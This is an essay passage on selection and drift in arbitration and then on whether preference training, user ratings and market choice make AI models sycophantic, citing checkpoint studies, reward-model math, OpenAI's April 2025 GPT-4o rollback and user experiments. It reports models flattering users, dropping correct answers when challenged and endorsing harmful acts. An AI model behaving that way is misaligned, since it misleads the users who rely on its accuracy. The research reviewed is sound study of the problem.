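In a hypothetical list of ten arbitrators, one would award 10 per cent of a claim, another 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. If one is chosen at random with no strikes, the expected award is 55 per cent. If both sides know how generous each arbitrator is and strike four names each, only those who would award 50 and 60 per cent remain, and the expected award is still 55 per cent. If only the firm knows, it strikes the four most generous while the customer strikes at random, and the expected award falls to 35 per cent.

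So far nobody has changed a decision, so this is a selection effect. But the arbitrator who would award 70 per cent never gets any work, and can fix that by becoming less generous. Egan and colleagues model this choice. Each arbitrator has a view of the fair award, and departing from it has a psychological cost. An arbitrator chooses how to rule so as to maximise:

chance of selection × (fee − θ × distance from the fair award)

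Here θ measures how much the arbitrator minds being unfair. The study sets the fee at $1,200, for a typical four-day case, and θ at $10,000, so each percentage point of unfairness is as bad for the arbitrator as losing $100. Suppose an arbitrator thinks 60 per cent is fair and has a 10 per cent chance of selection with a reputation for awarding that much. The expected benefit is 0.10 × $1,200, or $120. If a reputation for awarding 57 per cent raises the chance to 15 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.15 × ($1,200 − $300), or $135, so the arbitrator gains $15 by leaning three points towards industry.

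The other arbitrators can make the same calculation. A firm strikes the arbitrators who are most generous compared with the rest of the list, so when the others move towards industry, one who stays put becomes more likely to be struck. If arbitrators cared only about fees, they would all end up giving the lowest award possible. They would then be interchangeable, as Ashenfelter expected strike lists to make them, but customers would lose no matter who heard the case. Interchangeable arbitrators are therefore a sign of fairness only where both sides know whom to strike.

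In the model, customers lose a total of 8 percentage points, or about $60,000 on an average claim of roughly $750,000. Of this, 4.5 points come from firms being better at striking arbitrators, and 3.5 come from arbitrators competing to avoid being struck. The 3.5 points are drift, because they come from arbitrators awarding less than they themselves think is fair.

Nobody observed that drift directly. Comparing arbitrators cannot reveal a lean they all share, so the estimate depends on the model, and especially on θ. Egan and colleagues chose θ to match a rise of about 5 points in awards after the 2007 limit on strikes. The financial crisis began at about the same time and may have changed the claims customers brought. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they made the fee 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less important relative to fairness.

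Hiring an expert solves only part of a customer's problem, because arbitrators have already adapted to customers who don't hire one. In the 2021 version's simulations, one informed customer among many uninformed ones gained 8 percentage points, whereas each customer would gain 13 if all were informed.

### Simulated changes to the rules

Egan and colleagues used the model to simulate how other rules would affect awards, and the table gives the results. In the baseline, the list has ten names, each side can strike four of them, and the average award is 53 per cent.

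| Simulated change | Change in average award, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assign arbitrators at random, with no say for either side | +8 |
| Allow six strikes instead of four | −6 |
| Lengthen the list from ten names to fifteen | +3.7 |
| Lengthen the list to fifteen and allow six strikes | −0.7 |
| Double arbitrators' fees | −6 |
| Cut arbitrators' fees by a quarter | About +1 |
| Remove arbitrators' career incentives but keep the strikes | About +1 |

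In the model, more strikes and higher fees would be improvements if customers were as well informed as firms. When customers are uninformed, though, extra strikes mainly help the firm, and a higher fee makes an arbitrator more eager to avoid being struck. FINRA adopted the combination of fifteen names and six strikes for public arbitrators in 2017, and the model predicts that this slightly lowered awards.

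In the simulation, removing career incentives raises awards surprisingly little, because firms can still strike generous arbitrators and probably gain more from doing so when arbitrators follow their own differing views. Random assignment raises awards much more because it also removes the strikes, but it makes the outcome depend more on which arbitrator is assigned. Awards are about 24 per cent less variable under the present system than they would be under random assignment, which a cautious customer might value. Most of the simulated gain from random assignment also goes to customers with large awards. The award that only one customer in ten exceeds would rise from 73 to 89 per cent of the claim, while the award that nine in ten exceed would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent.

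Securities arbitration may not be typical. The 2021 version also includes 965 cases from the AAA and 391 from JAMS, another large American provider, over matters such as banking, telephones and health care. In those cases too, arbitrators who awarded less tended to hear more cases, but the records contain so little detail about each claim that this is only suggestive.

### Employers that arbitrate often

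Research on employment disputes has mostly compared results for different employers, because researchers rarely have the lists of arbitrators the parties chose from. An early study, *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes?* (Bingham, 1995), found that employees recovered a larger share of what they claimed than employers did, contrary to the theory that arbitrators would favour the side with more money to pay them.

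In *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997), the same researcher, who now publishes as Lisa Blomgren Amsler, examined 270 commercial and employment awards from 1993 and 1994. She counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once. Repeat players won significantly more often than one-time employers. When employees won, they recovered 11 per cent of their claim from repeat players and 48 per cent from one-time employers.

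The gap is large, but the two groups of employees may have had different kinds of claims. Some employees arbitrate under a contract they negotiated individually, often as senior executives, and others under a standard procedure the employer imposed on its staff. Colvin notes in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* that two later studies found lower win rates under the imposed procedures. A large employer with a standard procedure is likely to appear in arbitration more than once, so some of the apparent effect of appearing repeatedly could come from weaker contracts.

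Colvin avoided this mixture by using only cases under employer-imposed procedures. A California law requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about such cases, and the AAA published them for its cases nationwide. Of 3,945 cases that ended between 2003 and 2007, arbitrators decided 1,213 by an award. Employees won something in 21.4 per cent of the awards, and the median award to a winner was $36,500. In an earlier sample of federal discrimination trials, employees won 36.4 per cent of the time, with a median award of $150,500.

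Colvin warns that this comparison may involve different kinds of cases. Arbitration is cheaper, so it may attract smaller claims. According to Indisputably's *New California Data on Employment Arbitration*, employers that adopt it may also have complaint procedures that resolve the strongest cases early. Even a low employee win rate against employers in general would not show that arbitrators favour employers likely to return.

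Colvin also found that employees won less often, and received less, against employers with several cases. They did worse on average when the arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer. Colvin accepts that greater resources and expertise could explain the advantage of repeat employers, but thinks the result for repeated pairings of employer and arbitrator supports some of the criticism of arbitration's fairness.

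Settlements alone could give repeat employers their advantage. Suppose a large employer and a small one each face 100 claims, of which 40 deserve to succeed. The large employer's lawyers recognise 30 of the good claims and settle them. If arbitrators decide the remaining 70 claims correctly, they will rule for the employee in 10 of them, or 14 per cent. If the small employer settles nothing, equally accurate arbitrators will rule for the employee in 40 per cent of its cases. In Colvin's data 59 per cent of cases settled, so settlement rates could easily have differed this much between employers.

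The result for repeated pairs is harder to explain through settlement, but selection could still account for it if an employer seeks out arbitrators who have ruled in its favor before. The employer's lawyers may also have learned which arguments a particular arbitrator finds persuasive.

### Companies with hundreds of consumer claims

Horton and Chandrasekher (2015), in *After the Revolution*, extended this research to consumers, using about 5,000 AAA cases from 2009 to 2013. Companies that arbitrated very often won more and paid less than one-time companies, according to Disputing's summary of the paper. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015) objects that earlier researchers, including the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had not found such an effect.

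Some of these companies are in arbitration often because lawyers filed scores of separate claims against them, as contracts often stop consumers from joining together in a class action. Those lawyers return too, even though each client has only one case, so they have good reason to keep records on arbitrators. If companies still do better in such cases, their knowledge of the arbitrators is a less convincing explanation than it is in securities arbitration. Claims that a lawyer files in bulk may instead be weaker on average, and a company that has answered fifty nearly identical claims will have a well-practised defence.

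### A provider that depended on one side

The organisation that supplies the arbitrators can also come under pressure. Klement and Neeman point out that if one party chooses the provider, the provider has a reason to drop arbitrators who rule against that party. An equal right to strike names from the provider's list then protects the other side very little, because the list already favours the party that chose the provider.

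The National Arbitration Forum was one of the three largest American arbitration providers, all of which promised neutral arbitrators. Much of its work was debt collection, in which credit card companies and debt buyers brought claims against consumers. The companies had written the contracts that sent these disputes to the Forum. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the Forum, alleging that it presented itself as independent while hiding financial ties to the debt-collection industry. The Forum settled within days and agreed to stop administering consumer arbitrations, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

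The alleged conflict concerned the Forum's owners and its business, so the case provides little evidence of whether individual arbitrators changed their decisions. It does show that an arbitrator who has no contact with a company can still depend on that company for work, because the company can replace the provider the arbitrator works through.

### Separating the arbitrator from the party

A company that wins often may owe its record to the arbitrators or to its own advantages. Chandrasekher and Horton distinguish two kinds of advantage in a later paper, whose abstract Public Citizen reproduces. Companies might improve with practice in arbitration, or those that arbitrate often might have had better lawyers and stronger defences from the start. A company that benefits from practice should do better in its twentieth case than in its first, while one with better lawyers and stronger defences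 should do well from the beginning, and also in court, before judges it did not choose.

To find an arbitrator effect, researchers need to compare decisions by the same arbitrator. An arbitrator who hopes for more work should favour an employer with fifty cases over a one-time employer, while one with a settled sympathy for employers should favour both equally. The comparison is fair only if the claims are similar. Colvin's records named the employer and the arbitrator but did not give the legal basis of the claim.

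Arbitrators who know they are hearing their last case would be even more revealing to observe. They would have the same sympathies as before and face the same company lawyers, but they would have no further appointment to lose.

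## Does training on approval make models agree with users?

Researchers can test whether preference training makes an AI model agree with users more if its developers publish a saved copy, called a checkpoint, from the end of each stage of training. They put the same questions to the checkpoints from before and after preference training. If the later checkpoint agrees more often with users' mistakes, something in that stage caused the change. Arbitrators can't be tested this way, because nobody can return an arbitrator to the time before his first appointment and have him decide the same case again.

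Such tests, and the mathematics behind preference training, show that this training can make a model agree with users more when the ratings favour agreement. It doesn't always do so, and the open models that researchers have tested already agreed with users a good deal before it began. The tests are also weaker evidence about human approval than they seem, because other AI models supplied the preferences for at least two of the three main model families.

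### When agreement earns the higher score

In idealised preference training, an answer with score r gains weight by a factor of e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user states something false, and the model's possible answers either agree or correct the user. Let p be the share that agree before training, r₁ the score of an agreeing answer and r₀ the score of a correcting one. After training, the share that agree is:

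p × e^(βr₁) / (p × e^(βr₁) + (1 − p) × e^(βr₀))

This share is larger than p if agreement scores higher than correction, and smaller if agreement scores lower. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version, in which answers of the same kind can have different scores. In that version, agreement rises exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

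For example, a model might agree with a false claim 40 per cent of the time before training and correct it the rest of the time. If agreement scores 1, correction scores 0.5 and β is 2, the term for agreement is 0.4 × e² = 2.96 and the term for correction is 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63. Training therefore raises the rate of agreement to 2.96 / 4.59, or about 64 per cent. The same training would raise a starting rate of 2 per cent to only about 5 per cent.

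In both cases the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7, but this changes the rate of agreement much less when the odds started out tiny. Biased scores therefore do the most damage on questions where the model already gave mixed answers. Low starting odds offer less protection if developers repeat the process, starting each round from the last round's model. With the same scores, the model that began at 2 per cent would reach 13 per cent after a second round and 29 per cent after a third.

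When training is strong, agreement can rise even if agreeing answers score lower on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. If 40 per cent of answers agree before training, weak training (β = 0.1) slightly lowers that share, while strong training (β = 2) raises it to 91 per cent because the charming answers become much more likely.

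### How raters create the gap

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons between answers. Only comparisons that pair an agreeing answer with a correcting one can teach it to score one kind higher than the other. Under the standard formula that links scores to choices, the half-point gap in the example means raters pick the agreeing answer only about 62 per cent of the time.

Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction. The formula averages the logarithms of the odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the user's error is obvious. The average is then slightly below zero, and correction gets the higher average score.

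Much of the evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with the user goes back to Sharma and colleagues, who studied five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Shapira and colleagues report that Sharma's team found raters more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after the team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

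Raters might prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because those answers seem kinder, even if the raters do not share the belief. They might also hold the same belief and think the answers are correct. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then the mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

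Researchers have tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or an objection to the model's answer, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Training with these reward models would therefore push a model towards accuracy on most questions and towards the user's error on a large minority.

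In a second test, a fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each question, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, although picking among finished answers does not change the model itself. A copy that had gone through preference training was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned copy.

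### What human ratings favour

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human comparisons. They used an automated grader to rate each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. They calculated the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

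| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred answer more agreeable** | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| **Equally agreeable** | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| **Less agreeable** | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims (points)** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| **Gap, valid factual claims** | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| **Gap, contested moral claims** | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
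| **Gap, invalid moral claims** | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. Part of this preference is harmless, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a valid claim. The sycophancy argument depends on cases such as those in the last row, where the user makes an indefensible claim about morals or personal relations. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation there by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

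Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so their large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture about people who rate their own conversations. But HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall, and its crowdworkers only judged as though they had written the requests. The collections also differ in topic and in their instructions to raters. A proper test would have the people who asked the questions and strangers judge the same pairs of answers.

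If most users' claims in a collection are valid, raters will mostly be right to reward agreement, but a reward model trained on their ratings may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train a model on any of the three collections. Their gaps also don't control for other differences between answers, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer or more complete.

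### Approval from an AI judge

When an AI model rates answers in place of people, its written criteria, known as a rubric, can reward agreement with the user even though the model has no feelings to flatter. From a list of 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 as likely to have this effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus then wrote rubrics for them from instructions that never mentioned sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

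For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases and the second in 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent under a neutral rubric. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than favouring its opposite in all 20 cases, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 after 1,000.

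The experiment isolates the rubric's effect well, because the paired copies differed only in the rubric. But the effect is small, less than half the increase the researchers saw when they gave finished models a profile of the user. They had also chosen the 20 values to find an effect; with 20 values picked at random, some rubrics raised agreement and others lowered it. An ordinary rubric may therefore do no harm, but a developer can't assume that one written to encourage kindness won't affect accuracy.

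### Agreement at each stage of training

If preference training is the main source of sycophancy, sycophancy scores should jump when it begins. Yang and colleagues checked this by giving three tests to every checkpoint of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, families of small models whose developers released checkpoints and detailed training recipes. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

The first test, SycEval, records how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a user gives increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the second, users describe their beliefs and ask the model to take one of two sides on politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored those beliefs would score about 50. The third combines several measures from Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT, such as emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing.

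| Test and model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abandoning correct answers: SmolLM3** | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| **OLMo 3** | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| **Tülu 3** | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| **Matching opinions: SmolLM3** | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| **OLMo 3** | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| **Tülu 3** | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
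| **Social sycophancy: SmolLM3** | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| **OLMo 3** | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| **Tülu 3** | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned checkpoint scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The three increases in social sycophancy from the base model to the fine-tuned one were far larger, at 27 to 35 points. These results are strong evidence that sycophancy in these models does not come mainly from preference training.

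The 92 per cent figure, from Tülu 3's opinion test, nevertheless understates what preference training can add, because it includes agreement already present in the base model. The score on that test rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the preference-trained one, and preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, or 36 per cent. Some scores also had little room left to rise, such as SmolLM3's 91.8 on the same test.

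The largest late increase came after the stage that Yang and colleagues label preference training. OLMo 3's tendency to match users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, about 29 per cent of the prompts for this stage were general chat rather than maths problems or programs that a computer can check. Another AI model scores the chat answers, sometimes without a reference answer. The final stage therefore still rewarded a form of approval, but nobody has shown that this caused the increase, since Yang and colleagues did not test the chat prompts separately.

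They examined the training data by finding a pattern of internal activity in each model associated with agreeing with a user's opinion, then measuring how strongly samples of the data produced it. The four collections with the highest scores in each model family were all fine-tuning data, and many of the highest scorers involved personas or cheerful, subjective language. The models were also trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But within the preference data, the preferred answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, an imbalance that could raise agreement.

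### Deferring to a claim and yielding to an objection

Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, partly because they tested different behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested two kinds of sycophancy separately in 13 checkpoints from five model families. In one test, the user made a claim before asking the question, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

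They also separated how strongly a claim influenced a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a base model considers the right answer three times as likely as a wrong one, and a user who guesses the wrong one multiplies its relative odds by four. The model switches to the wrong answer. After further training, the model considers the right answer 20 times as likely, and the same guess multiplies the wrong answer's relative odds by ten. The model now keeps its answer, even though the guess influenced it more. A test that only counts changed answers would rate the trained model as less sycophantic.

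Base models already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this was a reaction to the mere mention of an answer, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. Later training kept the ranking of sources by influence much the same, but in most model families it greatly increased the influence of a credible source.

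When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", however, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6 and 52 per cent of the fifth in which they were most confident. When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer, models adopted it in 12 to 52 per cent of cases if the suggestion came before they answered, and in 61 to 100 per cent if it came afterwards.

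These models therefore learned to yield to objections after their base training, but not necessarily from preference training. Tülu 3 yielded most after fine-tuning, and preference training then made it yield less. OLMo 2, an earlier model from OLMo 3's developers, yielded more after each stage. Fine-tuning may have this effect because users who object in example conversations are often right, so a model learns to treat an objection as a sign of error.

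The high base-model scores in Yang and colleagues' first test are compatible with this, because their rebuttals included reasons and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' objection included neither. The base version of Llama 3.1, which the Tülu 3 developers started from, also switched its answer about half the time when the user named an alternative.

### Whose preferences the open models learned

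This stage of Tülu 3's training used ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas the theory concerns raters who like agreement and are usually assumed to be people. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers collected four answers to each request from different models, and GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers then paired the answer with the highest average rating with a lower-rated one. The honesty and truthfulness criteria reward accuracy, which may explain why Tülu 3 abandoned fewer correct answers after this stage.

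OLMo 3's developers obtained nearly half of their 260,000 comparisons without asking anyone to judge the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The developers counted on the larger model usually writing better answers. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

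Blank and colleagues found that preference training greatly increased one kind of sycophancy, abandoning correct answers when challenged. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that OLMo 3 could answer correctly and challenged its answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicted the answer. The fine-tuned checkpoint abandoned its correct answers 12 per cent of the time, and the preference-trained checkpoint did so 32 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points in the same tendency in OLMo 3. They used harsher rebuttals, which overturned many of the fine-tuned model's answers even before preference training and so may have left less room to detect a change.

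Nothing in the preference data obviously rewarded giving way to users. Only 11 of the conversations included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. Preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9 and 6.4 per cent). When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6 per cent of the time. If models learn sycophancy from raters' preferences, training on these comparisons should have discouraged it.

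The cause seems to be which model wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give way under pushback. OLMo 3 learned to write more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B, and in doing so it also learned to give way. After training only on pairs of the two models' answers, it gave way 35 per cent of the time. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

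They repeated the training with 15 pairs of models. The ratio between the two models' own rates of giving way explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests that the trait left faint traces throughout the data. Yang and colleagues may have picked up the same traces when they found that preferred answers produced more of the internal pattern associated with agreement.

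When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, the increase was less than half as large. A preference pair can therefore change this behaviour more than an ordinary example does, so the volume of data is a poor measure of each stage's influence. The choice of pairs also matters. Tülu 3's original preference training made the model slightly less likely to give way, but when Blank and colleagues substituted answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

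So preference training can increase sycophancy even if no rater rewarded it. Such an increase is an effect of the training stage, but it is poor evidence that approval corrupts judgment. It is unclear why Qwen3-32B gave way so readily. Human approval may have shaped that model, or its developers may have passed on the trait from another model.

The fine-tuning data has the same problem. More than a quarter of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples are maths and coding problems with solutions by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which had been through preference training. OLMo 3's developers used several GPT models to write examples of tool use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that approval could have influenced their models this way and that they cannot trace it, because the companies keep their training methods secret. They looked for signs of it in one collection of human preferences, which scored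 below both the fine-tuning and the preference data on their internal measure, but this does not rule out an influence from the companies' much larger private collections.

A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would start from a base model whose training text predates AI assistants and fine-tune it only on example answers written by people. Researchers would then train one copy on ratings from users and another on ratings for accuracy.

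### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used approval from real users directly in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

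OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

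An invented example shows how a modest change in weights alone can have this effect. Suppose correction scores one point above agreement on the main signal, while agreement scores two points above correction on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, correction leads by 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60 per cent, agreement leads by 0.2. With β at 2, a model that initially agreed with a false claim 40 per cent of the time would agree 23 per cent of the time after training under the first weighting and 50 per cent under the second.

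OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI released the model because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

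By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new version had been fully available for only a few days.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it shapes its models. Its fuller account a few days later identified the new reward signal based on that data. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the data differently or given it less influence.

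These accounts are valuable because the company had access to the training records and was admitting a mistake. They show that OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic model after giving user approval more influence, but not how much of the sycophancy the thumbs data caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, and it reported that memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

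User approval may have caused drift through the thumbs data. It also acted as selection, because users' approval in the A/B test helped persuade OpenAI to release that version despite its testers' doubts.

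## Do users choose the models that agree with them?

Even a developer that doesn't train its models on user ratings needs people to keep using them. If people prefer models that agree with them, competition could favour sycophantic models whatever the training method. In experiments, people prefer a model that takes their side to one that argues against them. But they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary models already provide, and agreement probably attracts them less when they can check the answers.

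### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a later version of which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and more than 6,000 statements about harmful acts. On the requests for advice and the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user 49 per cent more often than people did, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The models also endorsed the harmful acts 47 per cent of the time.

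The 49 per cent probably means percentage points. In the 2025 version, the gap between models and people was 47 points on general advice, where people endorsed 39 per cent of the actions. It was 51 points on the Reddit posts, where people endorsed none of the actions because the researchers had selected posts on that basis. The general-advice score ignores replies that took no explicit position, so for the median model it is based on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. A model that was usually even-handed and occasionally praised the user could therefore still score high.

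Cheng and colleagues then tested how people react to such replies. The 2025 version of their paper covers two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the published version includes more than 2,400 participants. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either cleared or blamed them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how participants' ratings of the model and their own attitudes in the agreeing condition differed from those in the disagreeing condition.

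| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality of the replies** | +9% | +9% |
| **Trust in the model's competence** | +6% | +8% |
| **Trust in its morals** | +6% | +9% |
| **Stated likelihood of using it again** | +13% | +13% |
| **Belief that one was in the right** | +62% | +25% |
| **Willingness to repair the conflict** | −28% | −10% |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined willingness to apologise, to act to improve the situation, and to change one's own behaviour. The agreeing model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why it reduced this willingness.

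Stanford reports that participants rated the two kinds of model as equally objective. Agreeing models rarely told users outright that they were right, and often used neutral, academic language. One user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

The main weakness of the second experiment is that the comparison model was hostile, not neutral. People may have good reason to trust a model less after eight exchanges in which it treated their behaviour as morally unacceptable. Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts, which were ambiguous, so participants who became surer that they were right were not necessarily mistaken. Their preference for support over condemnation therefore doesn't show that people prefer flattery to a fair answer.

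### Flattery against a neutral model

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model. They had GPT-4o answer without instructions to take a side, then removed any remaining validation in a second step. In one experiment, 500 people each briefly discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic model, a neutral one and a challenging one, all unlabelled, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

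The sycophantic model received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging model were more likely to call its advice the most objective. Nearly half the participants preferred one of the alternatives, but a company that had to offer everyone the same model would still have a reason to offer the sycophantic one.

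Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI model were assigned 12 conversations with it, on topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Participants with the sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral model did, and felt increasingly understood, even though the model had no access to earlier conversations.

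By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the model as from friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral model. They spent about as much time with other people as users of the neutral model did, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 points against 5.70). Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this lower satisfaction to comparison with the model, which made people feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

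The effects on judgment were weaker. Users of the sycophantic model were not significantly more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not lead participants to blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues had asked people about their own conduct, so the findings don't directly conflict, but they suggest that the disapproving model accounted for some of the large differences that Cheng and colleagues found.

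People assigned to the challenging model did not drop out significantly more often than the others. This is weak evidence about whether real customers would leave, because Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to finish. The experiment may also understate the effects of months of ordinary use. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

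### How much agreement is enough

Ordinary models already agree with users a good deal, so a company considering a more agreeable model needs to know whether users would like it better than the current one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. They gave one version no special instructions, told another to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told a third to be gently supportive, and told the fourth to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

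| | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Gently supportive | Agree regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct after repeated challenges** | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| **Cleared both sides of a quarrel** | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
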